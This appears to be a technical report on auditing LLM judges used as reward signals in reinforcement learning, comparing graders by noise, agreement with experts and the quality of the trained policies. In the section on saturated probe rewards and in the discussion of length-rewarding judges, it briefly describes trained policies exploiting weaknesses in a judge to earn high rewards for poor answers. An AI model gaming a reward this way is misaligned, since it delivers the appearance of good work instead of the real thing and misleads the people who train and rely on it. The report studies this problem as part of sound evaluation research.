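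In the small repeat audit, one judge scored five responses twice. The two scores have a variance of 0.5 for four of the responses and 0 for the fifth, so the noise, which is the average of these variances, is 0.4. The responses' average scores have a variance of 1.05. Adding half of the noise, 0.2, gives a variance of 1.25 for single scores. The signal is 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85, and the SNR is √(0.85 / 0.4), or 1.46.

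The one-way ICC equals SNR² / (SNR² + 1). Here SNR² is 2.125, so the ICC of the same scores is 2.125 / 3.125, or 0.68. SNRs of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to within-prompt ICCs of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Zheng and colleagues define their SNR as a ratio of variances, so it is the square of the SNR used here.

Chen and colleagues describe the screen without giving values for $P$, $N$ and $J$, a cutoff, or a list of which rewards passed or failed. They say they reject a judge if noise dominates the apparent differences between responses, which suggests a cutoff near an SNR of 1. When they built pairs of better and worse responses for an earlier training stage, they did use a numerical cutoff. They dropped any pair whose factuality scores differed by less than 0.10, because judge variability could have decided the order. In the remaining pairs of document summaries, the median difference was only 0.14.

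The team ran the screen while adjusting the judge model, its instructions, its reasoning effort and the number of criteria per call. Based on the results and the expert checks, they used small judges for simple tasks and full reasoning only for the hardest ones. They also grouped several related claims into one call, after testing how many a judge could handle before its grading became ambiguous.

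Chen and colleagues call the SNR an imperfect diagnostic but say that it predicted whether a reward would improve during training. For the smaller model, the reward for general legal answers rose from about 0.87 to 0.94, while the reward for the completeness of research reports stayed nearly flat. But they don't publish the SNR of each reward, so outsiders can't check the prediction. A rising reward is also weak evidence of a good judge, because a judge that only rewarded length would have a high SNR, and its reward would rise quickly as the policy learned to write more.

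For the same reason, the SNR of a judge whose scores are independent of quality has an expected value of zero only if the scores are also independent of length, layout and everything else that differs between responses. Their statement leaves out this second condition, so it is too strong.

### Checking the judge against experts

Chen and colleagues say the screen doesn't establish calibration or replace expert review. Their clearest comparison of a judge with experts concerns DeCE, a method for grading answers to legal questions. DeCE extracts criteria from the required parts of a reference answer and checks how many the model's answer meets. It also checks whether the reference answer supports each claim the model makes.

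DeCE's scores correlated at 0.78 with those of four legal experts, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave each answer a single mark. Experts who reviewed the extracted criteria found that about 12% needed revision. But DeCE is an evaluation method, and the training judges worked from different rubrics, so the 0.78 doesn't apply to the training rewards.

Another of the team's experiments shows why calibration needs its own check. When the team used reward models to pick the best of several answers, the scores correlated so weakly with quality that the choice was close to random. Yet most reward models would pass the screen, because they are deterministic and so have no judge noise.

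### Choosing among five graders

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) audited five candidate graders to find one for all the training runs in *Eat Your Precision*. They wanted to fix a known problem with rubric rewards. A policy that earns points only for meeting criteria learns to write long responses full of unnecessary or incorrect material. Their reward, FORK, also includes the share of a response's units (roughly, its sentences) that are both necessary and factually correct.

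FORK and the methods they compared it with require five kinds of judgment:

- Rubric satisfaction: whether a response meets a criterion.
- Holistic preference: which of two responses is better overall.
- Necessity: whether a unit contributes something the response needs.
- Factual correctness: whether the claims in a unit are correct.
- Threshold: how much credit a unit must earn to count as necessary.

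The audit set was 40 randomly chosen responses to medical prompts, all written by the policy before training. The reference labels were the majority judgments of three frontier models: GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The table shows each candidate's Pearson correlation with these labels.

| Judgment | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4.1 Mini | gpt-oss-20b |
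|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric satisfaction | 0.719 | 0.735 | 0.606 | 0.639 | 0.591 |
| Preference | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.846 | 0.796 |
| Necessity | 0.534 | 0.575 | 0.563 | 0.447 | 0.348 |
| Factual correctness | 0.703 | 0.542 | 0.677 | 0.579 | 0.350 |
| Threshold | 0.760 | 0.780 | 0.688 | 0.711 | 0.679 |
| **Average** | 0.714 | 0.696 | 0.672 | 0.644 | 0.553 |

Ryu and colleagues chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B because it had the highest average. Without the factual correctness row, the larger Qwen model would be ahead, 0.735 to 0.717.

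A confidence interval shows how much 40 responses can tell a developer. For a correlation $r$ from $n$ independent observations, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

If each response counts as one observation, the winner's 0.703 on factual correctness has an interval from 0.50 to 0.83, which includes the larger Qwen model's 0.542.

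The real interval is probably narrower, because a grader judges the factual correctness of every unit separately. Ryu and colleagues don't state how many judgments lie behind each correlation, but in another analysis they divided 40 such responses into 723 units. With 723 independent judgments, the interval would run from 0.66 to 0.74. But units from the same response aren't independent, because a grader that misunderstands a medical question may misjudge several of them. If errors within a response have a correlation of 0.1, the 723 units are equivalent to about 268 independent ones and the interval widens to 0.64 to 0.76, so the lead on factual correctness still looks real.

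The gap of 0.018 between the two Qwen models' averages is too small to distinguish from chance. Both models judged the same responses, which cancels out some of the chance variation. But if their judgments have a correlation of 0.7, then with 40 responses the difference between their scores on one kind of judgment has a margin of error of about 0.16. Averaging the five kinds reduces this to about 0.07 if the errors are independent, which is still four times the gap. On a single kind of judgment, a developer would need about 3,000 responses to detect a gap that small. The audit does justify rejecting gpt-oss-20b, whose average is 0.16 below the winner's, but choosing between the two Qwen models on cost would have been just as reasonable.

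The results for separate judgments were more useful than the average. Necessity was the weakest judgment for four of the five candidates, so Ryu and colleagues changed their reward. FORK gives each criterion one credit and divides it equally among the units that address it, instead of asking the grader directly whether a unit is necessary. Three sentences that make the same point get a third of a credit each. A unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches the threshold.

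They then tested this method by deleting units from responses, starting with those it classified as unnecessary. The responses' rubric scores barely fell until 40% of the units were gone. When they used the grader's direct judgments instead, the scores declined gradually as they removed the supposedly unnecessary units.

The audit has some limits that more responses wouldn't fix. Pearson correlation ignores constant differences, so a grader that set every threshold 0.2 too high could have a perfect correlation and still classify useful units as unnecessary. If the frontier models share a mistake with a candidate, the candidate gets credit for it. Random sampling from a dataset with thousands of prompts will rarely pick two responses to the same prompt, so the correlations don't measure how well a grader ranks the responses within a group.

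### A procedure based on both cases

A developer can combine the two audits as follows. Some of the steps go beyond what either team did.

1. Sample several responses per prompt from the policy before training it. Chen and colleagues compare several responses to each prompt, and Ryu and colleagues use the policy that they are about to train.
2. Keep these prompts out of training. This is mostly inference. Chen and colleagues separate training tasks from validation tasks in advance, balancing them by difficulty and topic, but they don't connect this to the screen.
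3. Freeze the grader's model version, instructions, temperature, reasoning effort and number of criteria per call. Chen and colleagues require identical settings for all repeated calls.
4. Score each response two or three times. The repeats come from Chen and colleagues, but the number is inference.
5. Score the same responses with a second judge, to separate one judge's peculiarities from noise. Ryu and colleagues partly support this, since they run several judges on the same responses, but they compare each one only with the reference.
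6. Collect reference labels for at least some of the responses. Both teams do this, one with legal experts and the other with frontier models.
7. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling prompts. This is inference, as neither team reports intervals for its audit.
8. Calculate the results for separate prompts and criteria. Chen and colleagues measure differences within prompts and then average them, while Ryu and colleagues report each kind of judgment separately.

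OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to a service the company is phasing out, recommends a simple version of steps 4 and 6. It advises developers to run several responses through a judge to check that its grading is stable. It also suggests checking that the judge ranks three answers in the same order as experts did. The guide gives no data on how well these checks work.

Developers who compare several graders should keep a second set of prompts for retesting the winner. If five graders were equally good, a single correlation measured on 40 responses would overstate the quality of the highest-scoring one by about 0.07, assuming again that their judgments correlate at 0.7 with each other. Repeatedly rewriting a judge's instructions to improve its result on the same audit set has a similar effect.

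### How many prompts and how many calls

The precision of a repeat audit depends mainly on the number of prompts. Suppose that each prompt has eight responses, the judge scores each response three times, and the estimated within-prompt ICC is 0.50:

| Prompts | Judge scores | 95% interval for the ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.07 to 0.85 |
| 10 | 240 | 0.36 to 0.62 |
| 50 | 1,200 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
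| 200 | 4,800 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

Adding prompts is more useful than adding calls on the same responses. With 1,200 scores, a developer could score 75 prompts twice, 50 prompts three times or 30 prompts five times, and the interval would be almost the same. Scoring 75 prompts twice is the best choice because it covers more of the material the policy will be trained on.

These intervals assume normally distributed errors of the same size on every prompt, which is unlikely for a real judge. Resampling avoids this assumption. A computer draws 50 prompts at random with replacement from an audit set of 50, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the responses, scores and labels for each drawn prompt and recalculates the ICC. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two graders, the developer calculates the difference between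 their ICCs in every round, which accounts for both having scored the same responses.

Drawing individual responses instead of prompts would usually make the interval too narrow. A judge that misinterprets a prompt may misgrade all eight responses to it, so those grades are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight.

### Choosing the responses that people label

Expert labels can cost far more than judge calls. Unell and colleagues give the example of a medical expert who charges $500 an hour and needs five minutes per response. At that rate, labelling all 400 responses to 50 prompts would cost $16,667, while labelling 25 responses would cost $1,042.

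The Metric Match method assumes that if a judge's agreement with other models on a subset is typical of the whole collection, its agreement with people on that subset will be typical too. In tests with 5 to 50 labels from collections of 300, it needed on average 32.5% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same error. The average error fell by 26.7% for the ICC but by only 9.1% for Krippendorff's alpha.

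A developer who runs one audit can't count on this gain. Unell and colleagues tested many combinations of data, judge, coefficient and number of labels, and Metric Match had a lower average error than random selection in 83.8% of them. In individual trials, it had the lower error only 53.8% of the time. The method presumably helps most by avoiding very unrepresentative subsets, which lowers the average error without beating random selection in many more trials.

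Metric Match's advantage also shrinks as the number of labels grows. For the ICC, it won 64.1% of individual trials with five labels and 48.4% with 50. It won only 50.8% of individual trials when the task was to decide whether a judge's ICC exceeded a threshold.

Metric Match is therefore most useful for a single estimate from 25 labels or fewer. With more labels, random selection works about as well and is easier to combine with a resampling interval, which assumes that the developer chose the prompts at random. Unell and colleagues also select individual texts, whereas an audit for GRPO would have to select whole prompts and label all or most of the responses to each. Nobody has shown that the method's gains carry over to that kind of audit.

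### Results for each prompt and criterion

Like an average ICC, a single SNR can hide prompts on which the judge is useless. Suppose an audit covers ten prompts, each with a noise variance of 1. The signal variance is 9 on two prompts, where the responses differ a lot, and only 0.05 on the other eight. The average signal variance is 1.84, which gives an SNR of 1.36 and a within-prompt ICC of 0.65, but the ICC on each of those eight prompts is about 0.05.

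Those eight prompts would still produce full-sized advantages, because GSPO divides by the standard deviation. Chen and colleagues calculate their SNR before this division, so prompts with large differences between responses count for more in the SNR than in training.

With eight responses and three calls, the estimate for a single prompt is too imprecise to interpret, as the first row of the interval table shows. A developer can instead average the signal and the noise over prompts of the same type or difficulty and calculate one ICC for each group.

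Results for each criterion matter because an error on one criterion can change the reward more than the same error on another. For several of its legal tasks, the Thomson team's judge scores four to six criteria from 1 to 7 and combines them with a geometric mean, which one low score can pull down sharply. Suppose a response scores 6, 6, 6 and 2, for a mean of 4.56. Scoring the weakest criterion one point too high would raise the mean by 0.49, while the same error on one of the others would raise it by only 0.18.

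Some of these rewards also have a pass-or-fail check. If the judge decides that a response isn't the kind of document the user requested, the reward is zero however good the writing is. A wrong verdict on this check distorts the reward more than any error on the scored criteria, so a developer should measure the check's error rate separately.

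## Does a better audit score predict a better trained model?

In one experiment, graders that agreed more closely with experts mostly produced better policies, but the policies trained with two graders that had the same kappa ended almost eight points apart. In another, the most accurate grader produced the worst policy. Such experiments are rare because each grader needs its own training run.

### Five graders and one policy

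Before choosing a judge for RuscaRL, Zhou and colleagues compared five candidates' judgments with those of experts on 940 criteria. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts with each candidate as the judge. GPT-4.1 scored the resulting policies on two medical benchmarks, LLMEval-Med and HealthBench-500 (500 HealthBench prompts kept out of training).

| Grader | Kappa with experts | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med | F1 with experts |
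|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.4 | 48.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.58 | 45.3 | 56.6 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.74 | 48.9 | 60.9 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 | 65.3 | 0.90 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.74 | 56.6 | 65.0 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 0.80 | 56.6 | 65.8 | 0.91 |

Training with the weakest grader still raised the HealthBench-500 score by 21.9 points, about two thirds of the 33.2 points gained with the strongest. On LLMEval-Med, the gain was about half of the best. The weakest grader was the same model as the untrained policy, so the policy improved a great deal using effectively its own judgment. The rubrics probably made this possible, because checking an answer against a list of criteria is easier than writing a good answer without one.

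The gains also levelled off. Replacing the Qwen3-32B grader with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B raised kappa from 0.76 to 0.80 but added only 0.2 points on HealthBench-500 and 0.5 on LLMEval-Med. The training data or the length of training, rather than the grader, may have limited the gains. A larger policy, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, did not exceed this limit either, reaching 54.9 with the Qwen3-32B grader.

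Across the five graders, kappa and the HealthBench-500 score have a correlation of 0.84. With so few graders, the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.99. Without the weakest grader, the correlation drops to 0.48.

### Why two graders with the same kappa differed

Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-120B both had a kappa of 0.74, but their policies finished 7.7 points apart on HealthBench-500 and 4.1 apart on LLMEval-Med.

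Imprecise kappas may be part of the explanation. With 940 independent criteria, a kappa of 0.74 has a margin of error of about 0.04, and the margin is wider if several criteria belong to the same response. The two graders may therefore not be equally accurate. But gpt-oss-120B and the largest Qwen model differed in kappa by 0.06, and this had no effect on the HealthBench-500 score, so imprecision alone is not a convincing explanation.

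The graders also seem to make different kinds of mistakes. The F1 score combines precision (the share of "true" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of met criteria that the grader marks as true). If $a$ is the share of criteria that the experts marked as met and $b$ is the share that the grader did, the definitions of F1 and kappa imply

$$F_1=\kappa+(1-\kappa)\,\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

All five graders judged the same criteria, so $a$ is the same for each. When two graders have equal kappas, the one with the higher F1 must have returned "true" more often. That grader is Qwen3-30B-A3B. Rounding in the published figures is too small to reverse the order.

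If the experts marked 58% of the criteria as met, Qwen3-30B-A3B would pass about 96% of met criteria and 24% of unmet ones, while gpt-oss-120B would pass about 82% and 6%. On a criterion that only one response in five meets, half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's passes would be wrong, compared with under a quarter of gpt-oss-120B's. The untrained policy earned only 23.4% of the available points, so it probably failed many criteria early in training. In Rad and colleagues' coding runs, false positives did more damage than false negatives when good responses were rare.

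Leniency is a plausible cause, but the data don't establish it. Kappa also doesn't account for how many points a criterion is worth, whether the mistakes follow a pattern that a policy could exploit, or how well the grader separates responses to the same prompt.

The gap could also be partly due to chance, since the grader comparison has no error bars. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues report a standard deviation over three runs of 0.4 for RuscaRL with its usual grader and 0.3 for the untrained model. Because the untrained model also varies, these figures may come largely from repeating the evaluation rather than the training. Evaluation noise is an unlikely cause of the gap, which appears on both benchmarks, but one unlucky training run would lower both scores.

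Another uncertainty is that the final evaluator, GPT-4.1, used the same grading instructions as the training graders, so a grader whose scores tend to match GPT-4.1's would have an advantage. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120B, but that can't fully explain why gpt-oss-120B did well, because Qwen3-32B did just as well.

The model trained with Qwen3-30B-A3B as its grader scored 7.5 points lower than the one trained with Qwen3-32B, a loss of 23% of the improvement over the untrained model. That gap is large for a developer choosing a grader, whatever its cause. Zhou and colleagues describe the loss as slight and recommend Qwen3-30B-A3B as a way to speed up training.

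### Correct verdicts with the wrong points

Zhou and colleagues also corrupted the rubrics and trained new policies with them. The table shows HealthBench-500 scores for ordinary rubric rewards and for RuscaRL, which adds hints from the rubric early in training.

| Rubric used for training | Ordinary rubric rewards | RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 56.4 ± 0.4 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 ± 0.6 | 49.3 ± 0.6 |
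| Vague criteria added | 43.7 ± 0.9 | 49.8 ± 0.4 |
| Half of the criteria removed | 43.2 ± 1.3 | 48.1 ± 0.3 |
| High and low points swapped | 8.4 ± 0.3 | 11.9 ± 0.6 |
| All signs reversed | 4.3 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 0.4 |

Reversing the signs, so that +3 became −3, pushed both policies' scores far below the untrained model's 23.4, as the learning condition predicts for a reward that favours bad responses. Swapping the high and low points was almost as harmful, presumably because the lowest-scoring criteria in these rubrics are penalties, so the policy earned points for mistakes.

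An audit of the grader's verdicts could not have detected the reversed signs. The criteria had the same wording as before, so the grader would have agreed with the experts just as often. To catch this error, a developer has to check the final reward, for example by testing whether it ranks a few good and bad responses correctly.

The policies seem to have learned to write worse answers without losing medical knowledge. Both policies trained with reversed signs scored within a point of the untrained model's 61.8 on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam.

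Removing half the rubric criteria lowered performance by 8.8 points with ordinary rubric rewards and 8.3 with RuscaRL. Both drops were slightly larger than the one from switching the grader from Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-30B-A3B. An incomplete rubric can therefore do as much harm as a weaker grader, and comparing the grader with experts on the remaining criteria would not reveal the missing ones.

### The most accurate probe trained the worst policy

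*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether small models can replace large judges. Its main method is a probe judge, which gets a score from a language model without having it write an answer.

As a language model reads a text, it converts each token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. For a probe judge, the developer shows the model a question, a response and one criterion, and takes the hidden state $h$ of the last token. A small classifier then converts $h$ into the probability that the response meets the criterion:

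$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

The language model stays fixed. Training adjusts only the classifier's weights $w$ and constant $b$ so that $p$ matches verdicts from a larger model, GPT-4o. The reward is the average of these probabilities over all criteria, weighted by points.

Xie and colleagues audited an 8-billion-parameter (8B) Qwen3 judge that writes out its verdicts, and probes built on four sizes of Qwen3. The audit set contained 300 science questions, each with a reference answer and an answer by Qwen3-4B, for a total of 4,518 verdicts. They measured accuracy by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "satisfied" and "not satisfied", with GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference labels.

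They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, using four responses per prompt and changing only the judge between runs. After 800 steps, GPT-4o scored each policy on 100 reserved questions.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Approximate kappa | Policy score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 0.232 | 0.170 to 0.301 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.59 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.67 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
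| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.70 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.73 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.22 | 0.594 | 0.523 to 0.662 |

The kappa values are this report's estimates, not the paper's. They are calculated as 2 × macro-F1 − 1, which is approximately right when both verdicts are equally common, and they are probably a little too low for the written verdicts.

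The 8B probe was the most accurate judge and trained the worst policy. The judge with written verdicts was by far the least accurate, but its policy had the second-highest score.

The difference of 0.137 between the policies trained with the 1.7B and 8B probes is larger than the margin of error from using only 100 test questions, which is about 0.10. The other differences are less certain. The 1.7B probe's lead over the written verdicts is only 0.049, and GPT-4o's final scores may favour the probe because GPT-4o also supplied its training labels. The intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they don't include chance differences between training runs, and each judge had only one run.

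The audit also tested different probes from the ones used in training. Xie and colleagues fitted the audited probes on 2,000 labeled responses and tuned them on another 400, but the reward probes had only 450 for fitting and 50 for tuning. The 8B probe that trained the policy may therefore have been less accurate than the audited one, which scored 0.864. A larger model's hidden state contains more numbers, so its probe has more weights to fit and could easily become overconfident with few labels, though the paper doesn't test this.

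### Rewards that barely differ

Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B probe failed because it gave nearly every response the same reward. They examined eight response groups for each of three judges at step 800:

| Judge | Mean reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with all four rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
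| 8B written verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

Eight groups are enough to show that the 8B probe behaved differently from the other two judges at this step. If only half of its groups were saturated, eight groups drawn at random would all be saturated less than once in 200 draws. The sample is too small, though, to establish how widespread saturation was over the whole run.

Accuracy could not reveal this problem because it uses verdicts, while the reward uses probabilities. Suppose one judge gives four responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 on some criterion, and another gives them 0.9990, 0.9992, 0.9994 and 0.9996. With a threshold of 0.5, both judges return "true" four times and have the same accuracy, but only the first judge's rewards differ noticeably across the four responses. The audit set also had just one policy-like response per question, next to a reference answer,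 so it could not test how well a probe separates several similar responses from one policy.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow if the reward varies little across the initial policy's responses. A reward model can rank responses perfectly and still give them nearly equal scores, so a more accurate reward model isn't necessarily better for training. The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

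GRPO complicates this explanation because it usually divides by the standard deviation, which would turn even a spread of 0.0005 into full-sized advantages. The resulting updates could still be useful if the rewards ranked the responses correctly. Comparing this ranking with GPT-4o's in the same groups would have tested this, but Xie and colleagues report only the spread.

The saturation may also have been a result of training rather than a cause of how it turned out. The comparison ended at step 800, and by then a policy that had found a weakness in the 8B probe would be getting nearly perfect rewards for poor answers. One answer from this policy kept repeating a label from the chat format, and GPT-4o scored it 0. A developer would need to measure the spread of rewards at the start of training too to tell the two explanations apart.

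Spread alone doesn't identify the best judge either. The written verdicts varied three times as much within groups as the 1.7B probe's rewards, but training on them did not produce a better policy.

### What the results mean for a cutoff

A cutoff on agreement is useful only if graders above it train better policies than graders below it. For the five RuscaRL graders, a kappa cutoff of 0.667 meets this condition, but it excludes only the weakest grader. Excluding that grader would be reasonable when better ones are affordable, but the result doesn't show that a kappa of 0.58 makes a reward useless. Stricter cutoffs work less well. Any cutoff that excludes Qwen3-30B-A3B also excludes gpt-oss-120B, whose policy tied for the best HealthBench-500 score. The customary "reliable" level of 0.80 would leave only the largest Qwen model, although two other graders trained policies that were practically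 as good.

Xie and colleagues' results support a cutoff even less. Based on the approximate kappas, a cutoff of 0.667 would accept the three larger probes, including the one that trained the worst policy. It would reject the written verdicts, which trained a policy about as good as the 4B probe's.

The two experiments can't be combined to find a better cutoff, because one measured agreement with human experts and the other agreement with GPT-4o, and together they cover only ten graders and two policies. A cutoff on another statistic might still work, such as a grader's within-prompt correlation with experts on the policy's own responses, which neither study measured. For now, only a large difference in agreement is a reason to prefer one grader over another. Xie and colleagues chose their judge by comparing the trained policies, which is the safest method for a developer who can do several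 short training runs.

### Seventeen reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison, using trained reward models instead of prompted judges. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores about 25%.

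The same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, was trained with each of 17 reward models using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which estimates the expected reward with a separate model instead of a group mean. Each trained policy's score is its average over nine tasks.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 54.1 |
| Nine built from Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
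| Three deliberately trained on reversed preferences | 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two built from Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 |

Among the nine matching reward models, a difference of almost 19 points in benchmark score had practically no effect on the policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6. This resembles the levelling-off in RuscaRL, but it starts at a much lower accuracy relative to the best available grader.

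The three spoiled reward models show that very low scores do matter. The one that scored far below chance damaged the policy, the one near chance left it almost unchanged, and the one above chance improved it a little. This fits the learning condition, although a benchmark score measures how often the reward model picks the right response on a different set of prompts, not its Youden's J during training.

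The Llama-based reward models are the clearest evidence against choosing a reward model by benchmark score. They had the three highest scores of all 17 but improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the reward model's base model and the policy. The gap remained when they repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

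These reward models could rank the untrained policy's responses well. In a separate test, the policy wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The Llama-based models did better on this test than any of the other 14 used in training. An audit on the untrained policy's responses would therefore have favoured them too and missed the problem, which appeared only once training began to change the policy.

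Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model. Their results don't show that prompted judges need to be related to the policy. In RuscaRL, a Qwen policy trained with gpt-oss-120B as the judge did as well as one trained with the best Qwen judge.

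## One judge, several answer formats

Changing only the format of a judge's answers can make its verdicts more repeatable or produce more ties. Zhang and colleagues tested three choices: whether the judge gives a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10, whether it writes a critique before or after the verdict, and whether it grades criteria one at a time or together. Most of the trained policies ended within a point or two of each other.

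### The experiment and its effect on the policies

Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger gpt-oss-20b. The prompts came from RaR-Medicine (17,011 questions) or RaR-Science (16,365), two datasets in which every question has its own rubric. The combinations of policy, judge and dataset make eight settings.

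A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each policy on two tests. For the medical policies, these were HealthBench and 500 reserved RaR-Medicine questions. For the science policies, they were ResearchQA, which covers 75 academic fields, and 500 reserved RaR-Science questions. This gives 16 comparisons for each change of format.

In the reference format, the judge reads one criterion per call, writes a critique and then returns true or false. The table shows the results of changing one feature of this format. The averages and intervals are calculated from the published mean scores, with each setting counted as one observation.

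| Change from the reference format | Higher score in | Average change (points out of 100) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 10 of 16 | +0.7 | −0.4 to +1.8 |
| Verdict without a critique | 8 of 16 | +0.3 | −0.7 to +1.4 |
| Verdict first, then critique | 12 of 16 | +0.9 | −0.3 to +2.2 |
| All criteria in one call | 6 of 16 | −0.8 | −1.4 to −0.2 |

These changes are about as large as the variation between runs. Scores in the reference format had an average standard deviation of 0.7 points. Zhang and colleagues don't state the number of runs, but if there were three per format, a typical difference would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Some of the larger gains look real. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings raised Qwen3-1.7B's ResearchQA score from 55.7 to 58.9, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.4. But a similar gain of 2.9 points for the other policy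 and judge means little, because the rating runs had a standard deviation of 7.1.

Counting wins is weak evidence too. If two formats were equally good and the comparisons were independent, a format chosen in advance would win at least 10 of 16 comparisons about 23% of the time. Batching (grading all criteria in one call) has the best-supported effect of the four, because it lowered the average score in seven of the eight settings.

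All four comparisons also use the same reference runs, so an unlucky set would make every alternative look better. This may have happened in the setting that combined Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the smaller judge and science prompts. Ratings, verdicts without critiques and verdicts before critiques all beat the reference there, by 3.0 to 4.4 points on average. Without this setting, the average gain falls to 0.4 points for ratings and 0.5 for verdicts before critiques.

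The training results include no scores for the untrained policies. In a separate test, untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 26.4 on 200 RaR-Medicine questions and 36.5 on 200 RaR-Science questions. Its trained versions scored 23.9 to 28.5 on medicine and 30.2 to 34.9 on science. The two tests may have used different grading formats, but training may have improved this policy very little. If so, the small differences between formats are a poor guide to how much the formats would differ in a more successful run.

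Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparisons with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both policy and judge, but reported only the best validation score for each test. Ratings did better in three of four comparisons, and batching did better in two. Putting the verdict first also did better in three, but it scored 3.5 points lower in the fourth, so its average was 0.5 points below the reference.

### What the audit measured

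The audit used fixed responses collected during training and five main measures:

- **Repeated-call agreement.** This averages the agreement over the ten pairs among five calls, so four "true" verdicts and one "false" give 60%. For ratings, a pair counts as one minus a tenth of the gap, so a 7 and an 8 agree 90%.
- **Decision-rule robustness.** The judge grades the response under strict, neutral and permissive instructions. The strict version accepts only what is directly observable in the response, while the permissive one also accepts what the response as a whole reasonably supports. For true-or-false verdicts, the measure is the share that stay the same under all three. For ratings, it is one minus a tenth of the range.
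- **Accuracy.** The reference label is the majority verdict of gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. For ratings, it is their average rating, and a one-point error again counts as 90% correct.
- **Tie rate.** This is the share of response pairs in a group with identical rewards, averaged over groups.
- **Uniform-group rate.** This is the share of groups in which every response has the same reward.

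The paper's example of a tie rate is a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and the six equal rewards account for 15 of them, so the tie rate is 53.6%. GRPO can still learn from this group because the rewards aren't all equal. The six tied responses each get an advantage of +0.47, while the other two get −0.28 and −2.56. Training can push the policy away from the worst response, but the rewards don't show which of the six is best.

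### Why the stability figures favour ratings

Ratings scored higher than true-or-false verdicts on both repeated-call agreement and decision-rule robustness in seven of eight settings. However, the formulas favour ratings by giving partial credit for near misses. A judge that picked "true" or "false" at random would score 50% on repeated-call agreement, while one that picked a number from 0 to 10 at random would score 64%. If it picked at random from only 4, 5 and 6, it would score 91%.

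Ratings raised accuracy in three of four settings with the smaller judge but lowered it in all four with gpt-oss-20b. Yet ratings trained the better policy most often with gpt-oss-20b, in seven of eight comparisons. The accuracy figures for the two formats aren't directly comparable, since only ratings can be partly correct.

### One group scored on both scales

Suppose a judge rates eight responses on one criterion, then rates them again. If asked for a verdict, it returns "true" for any response it would rate 5 or higher.

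| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Second rating | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Verdict, both times | true | true | true | true | true | true | false | false |
| Advantage from the first rating | +1.18 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.32 | +0.32 | −0.11 | −1.39 | −1.82 |
| Advantage from the verdict | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

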